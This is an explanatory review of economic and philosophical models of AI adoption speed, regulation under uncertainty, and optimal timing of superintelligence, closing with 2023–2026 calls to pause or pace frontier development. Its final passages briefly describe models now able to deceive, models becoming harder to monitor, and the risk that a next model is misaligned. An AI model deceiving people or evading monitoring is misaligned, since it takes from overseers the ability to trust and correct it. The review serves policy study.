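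In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that evidence comes with time. Each sector of their model economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. A disaster would damage every sector using the technology, in proportion to how capable the technology had become, and some sectors would be unable to switch back. One of their examples is language models in schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it was clear that they harmed learning.

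Nobody in the model knows whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes one less likely. If μ is the probability that there will be a disaster and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their illustration, μ, the probability that a disaster will eventually happen, starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that does happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. The formula then lowers μ to about 8 percent after twenty years without a disaster and about 3 percent after forty.

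The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. A sector should switch once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first, and adoption speeds up as a disaster comes to seem less likely. In the illustration, the damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 percent.

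A faster-improving technology can take longer to spread across all sectors. One reason is that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities. The other is that when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up little of their total. The first sectors still switch sooner, after about 9 years by the model's formula compared with about 18 in the slower case, but later sectors switch late enough to make the full transition longer. This result holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed the benefits. Where potential damage is small, sectors should adopt a faster-improving technology sooner.

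The 40-year figure is not a recommendation for AI. In the illustration, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by delaying at first. If it started out 10 percent better, the same formula would make the first sectors switch after about 10 years instead of 18. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution and say that nobody has good estimates of the numbers that matter most.

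Acemoglu and Lensman argue for regulation because firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt AI too quickly and sometimes in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. A single tax on using the technology would slow every firm down, but the most harmful uses could still come first. They suggest letting firms in low-risk sectors choose freely and barring use in high-risk sectors until enough time has passed without a disaster.

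Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that the case for delay depends on assuming that evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. His model has two periods, and the chance of spotting a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so no harm can be spotted in that period if nobody uses it.

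To see the effect, suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, and also a harm of 4 per period if AI turns out to be harmful. A planner who could never learn which it was should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. Now suppose that one period of full use reveals the truth and the planner can then withdraw. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the first period brings an average loss of 0.2. In the second period the planner keeps a safe AI and drops a harmful one, for an average gain of 0.7. Adoption is therefore worth the initial loss, and it remains so until the chance of harm reaches 40 percent. (These figures are invented and ignore discounting.)

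If the planner can't withdraw, the advice depends on what the planner believed at the start. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent would have adopted AI everywhere if no learning were possible, but should now begin with about two thirds of the economy. A planner who puts it at 28 percent would have stayed out altogether, but should now begin with about 43 percent in order to find out. Gans compares four cases:

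| How evidence arrives | Adoption can be undone | Adoption can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| From laboratory work | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

The entries compare the planner's first-period adoption with what it would be if no learning were possible. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more.

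Which row applies depends on the harm. Laboratory work is a good guide when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do, but Gans argues that it is a poor one when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, a chatbot that can write students' essays may discourage them at first and later tutor them. A one-term school trial would detect only the discouragement.

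His argument is strongest for harms like these, which build up slowly and leave time to respond. He focuses on jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity, and associates catastrophic harm mostly with future systems. Releasing a model to the public would be a dangerous way to find out whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Even for milder harms, a government can learn from a product's use only if someone measures its effects and has the power to withdraw it.

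### Adaptive speed limits

Governments are likely to face both evidence that comes with time and evidence that comes with wider use. Some side effects appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time, so neither a large, brief trial nor a small, long one would find them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator in this position.

In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can't scale back down. The larger the scale, the greater the benefit or harm. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or escapes some of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell what the company is learning or exactly what it wants. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any path the company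 might take.

An adaptive speed limit caps the scale of the technology in each period, based on what the regulator has learned so far. Below the cap, the company can operate freely and pays nothing. For example, a regulator might limit a company's largest training run to 10 units of compute this year, then allow 20 next year if the test results are clean but only 12 if they are worrying. The regulator sets the caps by working out what it would do with its own information if it controlled the technology directly.

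Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst case than the speed limit, whatever the company learns and however strong its taste for risk. In outline, the company may know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then no policy can do better than the regulator steering the technology itself. No policy can therefore guarantee more than that, and the speed limit guarantees at least as much. If the company goes right up to the limit, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stays below, it must have a reason, such as private test results or the hope of learning more before it commits. Society has more to lose and less to gain from going ahead than the company does, so whenever the company benefits from holding back, society does too.

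This reasoning works because the company is more willing to take risks than the public is. If a company held back a good product for fear of lawsuits, society would be worse off, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

Other policies can offer the same best guarantee, but a second theorem shows that the adaptive speed limit is the only one that is also time-consistent when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point at which a different policy for the remaining periods would be at least as good in every case and better in some. Any other policy with the same guarantee must use the same caps. If it also includes payments that encourage the company to move up towards a cap, the regulator will later want to remove them, because without them the company might stop sooner.

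That matters in practice because a legislature can't bind its successors, and companies plan around rules they expect to change. But the theorem assumes a regulator who always wants what is best for society, so it doesn't cover lobbying or a new government with other priorities.

The theorems also don't establish how high a cap should be. That depends on how likely the technology is to be dangerous and how bad the danger would be, and people already disagree about both. The model has one company, so it leaves out foreign rivals, and it assumes that the regulator can measure scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide where to set limits, who should set them and how to enforce them.

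They also show that the results hold if waiting gives people time to make a dangerous technology safer. How much safer a delay would make it is a separate question. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, observes that extra time helps only if safety research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how well it does so.

Koh and Sanguanmoo favour speed limits in principle, but they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments "seems premature" in hindsight. They write that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and that building them had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. Their paper dates from June 2026, so the judgement covers only the harm seen up to then. The point about learning is the stronger of the two, because a good outcome doesn't prove that a precaution was a mistake. In the worked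 example, acting at once can be the right decision even though the technology turns out to be safe 80 percent of the time. But if much of what researchers now know about dangerous capabilities came from studying models more powerful than those of early 2023, a pause then would have delayed some of the evidence it was meant to give people time to gather.

### The Collingridge and evidence dilemmas

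David Collingridge described a broader version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time they have evidence of those effects, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Gans describes this kind of lock-in, citing research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did. He recommends that governments fund several different approaches to AI, so that regulators have an alternative if they find a problem with the dominant one. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. A company that has put AI in charge of its accounts could follow that advice by keeping some staff who can still do the work.

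Governments can sometimes control a technology after it is widespread. They phased out leaded petrol and ozone-destroying refrigerants long after both had come into everyday use. Phasing out leaded petrol took decades, and people were exposed to lead throughout.

In January 2025, the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described a related "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to weigh a risk before there is much scientific evidence about it. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce.

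Collingridge was mostly concerned with technologies that become entrenched over many years, whereas the problem in the Safety Report can arise within months, before anyone depends on the new system. The report mentions two partial remedies. One is an early-warning system, which amounts to a set of triggers. The other is to require developers to show evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. This rule makes the developer do the research and bear any losses from delay while the answer is unclear, though it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

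### How much evidence to ask for

Some opponents of new AI laws say governments should regulate only once there is proof of harm. The best argument for this view is that the benefits of AI are already measurable, while many of the harms are still speculative. Gans cites several studies in which AI raised workers' productivity, especially among the less skilled or experienced. He also notes that fears about jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity resemble earlier fears about the internet.

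Even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. Gans reports research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after the law seemed likely to make more companies liable for faulty products. Evidence also helps legislators choose a remedy. If they don't know what causes a harm, they may pass a law that fails to prevent it and then consider the problem solved.

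Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are easy to count, such as fraud, will meet the standard first, while a catastrophe that has never happened can't meet it until it is too late. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s also called for more evidence to delay regulation. With AI, the companies that would face regulation hold much of the relevant evidence.

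They conclude that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, by making developers document their systems, report on risks and give outsiders access. People who want proof before restrictions have good reason to support this, since they can't get the proof without it. They may still object to the cost for small developers, or fear that reporting rules will become controls.

Agreement on disclosure would not settle how much evidence a government needs before it restricts anything. The right standard depends on what the measure costs. In the worked example, if no better evidence is on its way, acting at a cost of 10 to prevent a harm of 100 is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 10 percent. That threshold would be 1 percent if an equally effective measure cost 1, and 60 percent if it cost 60. As with triggers, a measure that is hard to undo calls for stronger evidence.

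## How long a delay is worth: the formal models

Several philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how long it is worth delaying advanced AI. In each of their models, waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. It also postpones the benefits, and some people will die before receiving them. A planner should therefore wait until another month of delay would do more harm than good.

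Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence now ends in catastrophe, and let c be the share of the benefits that a year's delay destroys. The delay costs something only if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − p. Another year is therefore worth waiting if

fall in p over the year > c × (1 − p)

People who accept this rule can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what belongs in c and how fast p would fall.

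### The simplest case

Suppose that only people alive today count, and that safe superintelligence would save all of them from disease and old age. About 62 million people, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive, would die during a year's delay, so c is 0.75 percent. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts that risk by more than 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6 percentage points. A one-month delay would have to cut it by more than 0.05 points.

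Out of 1,000 people, an immediate launch at 20 percent risk saves 800 on average. After a year's wait, 992.5 are still alive, and if the risk has fallen to 19.4 percent, the launch again saves 800. The cut in risk needed to offset the deaths during the delay is smaller when the initial risk is higher. At 80 percent risk it is 0.15 percentage points, since most of the people who died during the delay would have died in the launch.

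This calculation ignores future generations, the value of the year people live through while they wait, and any disaster other than AI that might strike in the meantime. It assumes that a successful launch saves everyone immediately, that nobody would be saved without it, and that somebody can choose the launch date. It also gives an extra thousand years of life the same weight for a 90-year-old as for a 9-year-old.

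### Bostrom's timing models

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom adds some of these factors one at a time. Bostrom is a philosopher who did much to establish the study of existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient might die during the operation but will die of the disease without it, and waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous.

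The paper takes a person-affecting view, under which only the interests of people who already exist count. Under an impersonal view, the interests of people whose existence depends on present decisions also count.

The first model is a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

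(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent. It would be 67 percent if those years were also twice as good.

The next model allows the launch to wait while safety improves. The death rate before launch is m₀ = 1/40 a year and the rate after a successful launch is m₁ = 1/1,400. The risk starts at p₀ and shrinks continuously at a rate r. The best time to launch is then

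t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if that number is negative. The table gives some of the results.

| Annual fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | About 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
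| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The table has 31 years where the paper has 14.3, because the paper's formula gives 31.) Waits are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily, because a short wait is enough if it improves quickly and waiting achieves nothing if it hardly improves.

The death rate matters more than the paper suggests. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, over three times the actual figure, because real deaths are concentrated in old age. With 0.75 percent in the same formula, a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year justifies waiting about 11 years instead of 8 months. The right answer is still a matter of years, but somewhat below 11, because the death rate of any fixed group of people rises as they age.

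### Discounting, quality of life and diminishing value

Many people care less about benefits further in the future. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3 percent a year, which reduces the value of living 1,400 years much more than the value of the 40 years people already expect. If the choice is between now and never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 to 44 percent by the model's formulas.

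By contrast, the prospect of better lives after the launch raises the limit on acceptable risk. If life would be twice as good, the limit in the discounted version rises to 72 percent. But when the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should wait at any risk above about 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards, because waiting improves their chances of reaching it.

People may also value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom therefore adds a mild form of risk aversion, based on surveys of how people trade off length of life. The next table compares all four versions for a case in which the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

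| Version of the model | 20% initial risk | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Substantial risk remains even after these seemingly cautious waits. In the last row, the best time to launch comes when launching still has an 18 to 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

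### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, people could launch superintelligence today. A more elaborate version separates the years before the technology exists from any pause between having it and deploying it. Bostrom argues that safety research would speed up once researchers had the system to study and could use it to help them. He assumes that risk then falls by 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for another year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five more years, and 2 percent a year after that.

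On these assumptions, pausing for 1.3 years at the end removes nearly half of the risk, while five years of slower work beforehand, at 5 percent a year, removes less than a quarter. If the technology is five years away and the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause lasts about 9 months. With an initial risk of 50 percent, it lasts 1.3 years. If the planner can also speed up the earlier stage, the best plan in the model is often to skip that stage. In the 20 percent case, the launch then comes after 1.3 years in total instead of nearly six.

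Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. The reasoning is sensible if late research is so much more productive, but the lengths of the pauses largely follow from the model's assumptions. The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout the results, and each is the point at which an assumed stage ends. Assuming a productive period of three years would give a longer pause.

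Two further versions change the death rate during the pause. In one, near-superintelligent systems make the world more dangerous and double the death rate, which shortens pauses. In the other, medicine cuts the death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch, and pauses get longer. For example, with the technology available now and a 50 percent risk, the pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and to almost 15 years if the discount rate is also halved.

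In the other version, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is but can test it, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk. Instead of following a fixed date, the planner launches after good results and waits after bad ones. In one case, with five years to go and 10 percent annual progress beforehand, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing provides the same benefit as a well-designed trigger, but only if officials act on the results.

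### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, and someone in poverty has less to lose. A healthy young person in a rich country can more easily wait for better odds. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch.

The best date depends on who counts as worst off. If people who die before about 70 miss out on a full life, and those who live past that age have already had one, the young have the stronger claim and the best date moves later. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He thinks people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most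 one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

That study shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would accept a large risk to their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. The paper considers old people's concern for their grandchildren, but suggests that young people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly offsets it.

### What critics object to

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, but in *Full speed ahead!* he attacks Bostrom's paper, mainly for counting only people alive today when Bostrom's earlier work was so concerned with future generations. Häggström calls the passage that sets future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusion as mere calculation, while policymakers may still act on it.

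Bostrom states the restriction in both the title and the text. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that other factors would matter to anyone deciding which date is best overall, and that the planned impersonal analysis might never get done. In reply to critics, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a better view, and that governments in practice do far more for present citizens than for people in distant millennia.

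That last point is true, but it isn't enough to support the model. A person can care much less about future generations than about living ones and still care whether there are any. Even modest concern changes the results. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the model that counts only years of life recommends launching after about 9 years, with the risk still at 32 percent and a life expectancy of 774 years. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to about 16 percent.

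Another reader made the same point with a thought experiment. The model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a randomly chosen 97 percent of people. Most people would find the second monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares about posterity should think the first is worse. Bostrom answered that the 97 percent figure describes only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that a lottery to kill people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

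Häggström also objects that the paper measures well-being and neglects what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, and terminally ill people might accept the risk. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he faults the paper for never mentioning consent. The formal models don't address this objection, because they calculate what would benefit people regardless of whether they consent.

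Other critics point out that the models give no probability to anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence. The version with falling death rates shows how much such medicine would matter, but not how likely it is. The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome, which leaves out futures in which AI helps a few people dominate everyone else permanently. Including those futures would favour waiting. Bostrom notes that many people might survive even a misaligned superintelligence, which would favour a shorter wait.

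### Counting future people

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and reached a very different answer. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, whereas extinction loses all of it. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

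The rule at the start of this section gives the same result. If the future's value is spread evenly over a billion years, a year's delay destroys one billionth of it, which is c, and a delay of 10 million years destroys one percent. With a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

The 2003 paper also considered the person-affecting view and acknowledged that speed matters much more on that view. The two papers therefore apply similar reasoning to different groups of people, and they conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

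Some people reject the impersonal argument altogether when it is applied to AI. *Why I Reject the Longtermist Argument Against Accelerating* says the case against speeding up AI rests on *Astronomical Waste*, and objects to judging AI by a standard that people don't apply to medicine, housing or war.

Someone who accepts the argument still has a reason not to wait forever, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese compares AI with these other dangers, especially future biotechnology and nanotechnology. Superintelligence could reduce most of them, so delaying it leaves people exposed for longer. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if AI risk is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it if AI risk is relatively low. War or a build-up of unused computing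 hardware could make AI more dangerous after a delay, while improvements in human intelligence could make it safer.

The rule depends on how fast the risks change, though comparing their sizes is a useful start. If AI risk were 50 percent and nobody was learning how to reduce it, delay would only add exposure to other dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the part due to AI at one in ten. That leaves about 7 percent for everything else, or roughly 0.07 percent a year. If c is 0.07 percent and AI risk is 20 percent, a year's delay must cut AI risk by about 0.06 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is a tenth of what the simplest case requires.

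Binder (2021) builds a model on this comparison in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. He was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors should accept larger gambles. This worried him because giving them better safety techniques might persuade them to launch sooner.

### How much risk to accept for growth

Economists have studied a version of the problem in which AI brings wealth instead of long life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to use it before stopping for good.

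How long a delay is worth depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but when γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

The other important quantity is v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. It starts at about 6, in line with American estimates of how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death. A further year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent but brings a 1 percent chance of losing something worth v times consumption. The expected loss equals the gain when v reaches 10, so the planner should stop AI at that point. v rises as AI makes people richer, and it rises much faster when γ is high.

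| γ | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 is a modest change in economics, where researchers use both values, but it cuts the acceptable risk from one in three to about one in twenty-three. With γ at 2, a person's well-being today is six sevenths of its maximum, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a single gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

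This limit doesn't apply to longer life. If AI doubled remaining lifespans without making anyone richer, the same person would accept a risk of up to 50 percent, ignoring discounting. Bostrom, summarising the paper, notes that the planner will tolerate much more risk if AI can reduce mortality. Someone who expects AI mainly to bring more goods and services should therefore be far more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

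### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A later paper by Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), puts a dollar value on safety. American agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, which means that people would pay about $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death. At the same rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's American output per head. Spread over ten years, that is more than 10 percent of output per head each year.

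Jones compares this with the pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The right amount to spend depends on how much risk each dollar removes as well as on willingness to pay, so his model includes both. In most of the cases he considers, the best level of spending is at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even when the model counts only people now alive. For the United States, 1 percent is about $300 billion, far more than anyone spends on AI safety.

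By the same calculation, a one-year delay that cut the risk by 0.6 percentage points would be worth about $60,000 to each American, and a government could compare that with the income lost by getting AI later. The figure is rough because it relies on values inferred from people's choices about small risks, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay, and nobody knows whether they apply to a risk that would kill everyone at once. These values are also much lower in poor countries, where people have less to spend on safety.

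### State hazard and step hazard

Jones's planner can keep AI risk down by stopping, but only if the danger comes from using or improving the technology and not from remaining at the level already reached. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state hazard is danger that accumulates with time spent at a capability level, such as the yearly chance that someone uses existing tools to make a weapon. A step hazard, which Ord calls transition risk, is danger that comes with each advance to a higher level, such as the chance that the next model is misaligned.

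Slowing down increases exposure to state hazards and can reduce step hazards. As an invented example, suppose the world must pass through a dangerous level with a state hazard of 1 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe is 18 percent if the world spends twenty years at that level, and just under 10 percent if it spends ten. If there were no other danger, going twice as fast would nearly halve the total risk.

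The step to the next level adds further risk. If that risk is 5 percent after twenty years of preparation, the total for the slow path is 22 percent. If it is 10 percent after ten years of preparation, the fast path is still safer, with a total of 19 percent. If it is 15 percent after ten years, the fast path is slightly worse, with a total of 23 percent. The two paths are equally risky when the step carries a risk of about 14 percent after ten years.

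In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the danger for a while. One reason is that society spends less time exposed to the risks at each level of technology. The other is that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and the future more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The danger then rises as technology advances and later falls, as air pollution has in many industrial countries, and faster growth brings the safer period forward.

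This is a serious argument against assuming that slower is safer, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their conclusion can fail if government policy is bad enough, or if acceleration itself adds enough to total risk. Both are plausible for AI. Companies in a race may neglect safety however rich their customers are, and a model that improves its successors could pass through several levels before a government had spent any of its new wealth on protection. The argument is also about technology in general, and a country could speed up vaccines and clean energy while slowing down frontier AI, getting richer without taking the most dangerous steps sooner.

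### Which assumptions drive the answers

The last table applies the different assumptions to one case with an initial AI risk of 20 percent. The middle column shows how many percentage points a year's delay must cut from that risk to be worthwhile at the outset. The right-hand column shows how long to wait if safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year.

| Assumption | Cut needed in the first year | Best wait |
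|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 0.75% die each year, a safe launch saves all | 0.6 | 10 years |
| Bostrom's life-years model, 2.5% die each year | 1.9 | 8 months |
| The same model, 0.75% die each year | 0.5 | 11 years |
| 2.5% die each year, launch adds only 20 years of life | 0.3 | 11 years |
| 2.5% die each year, 3% discounting | 1.3 | 2.6 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 2.9 | None |
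| Future people count, other extinction risks of 0.07% a year | 0.06 | 32 years |
| Future people count, no other extinction risks | Under a ten-millionth | About 160 years |

Including future people lengthens the best wait most, but the answers vary widely even for people who reject the impersonal view. In Bostrom's first timing model, either using the actual death rate or expecting a smaller gain in lifespan moves the best wait from months to about a decade.

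All of these waits assume steady progress on safety. If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, it would be best to launch at once in every row that counts only living people, but to wait more than a century in the row with future people and other extinction risks. Nobody has measured that rate of progress, as Gan observed about safety research in general, and it would probably change during a slowdown, depending on what researchers did with the time.

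## Arguments for and against a pause or slowdown

The formal models assume that researchers would use a delay to make AI safer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks researchers could have done little with a delay in 2023, when campaigners asked for a six-month pause, but could do a great deal with one now. Since then, calls to slow down have spread from campaigners to the people who build the most capable models. Those who want a slowdown disagree about how much to slow down, and many people in business, government and research oppose any slowdown.

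### The calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to end other AI research or withdraw products already on the market. Fortune (2023) soon counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, but the laboratories carried on training.

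FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would have no end date and would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 names on the first day, and FLI later counted almost 65,000. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern AI, as well as Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and seven former members of the US Congress.

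In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that their companies could be close to automating AI research and that no company or country could safely slow down alone. The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, written a day after the statement came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures, and Willison later recorded 1,324. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

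The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development, without saying that anyone should use it yet. Mowshowitz complains that opponents ignored this distinction, which allowed people with very different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

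In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asking the industry to slow down now, though without halting training. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed him. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk expected companies to hold back releases but thought research was unlikely to slow. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was letting evaluators in, which does not slow development.

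On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic had delayed its own next training run. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied with *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and they want a limit on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but it would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. Altman admitted in a post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that this was a "high-level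 idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### The case for slowing down

Amodei compares studying the dangers of AI in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, but today's can, so researchers now have something to study. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he would put the effort into running companies more carefully, alignment, testing, and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

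People who want a slowdown argue that safety research is falling behind capability research. Amodei says researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models, and OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. AI could speed up both kinds of research, which might keep the gap from widening, but capability research probably gains more from automation because it is easier to check whether a model writes faster code than whether it is honest.

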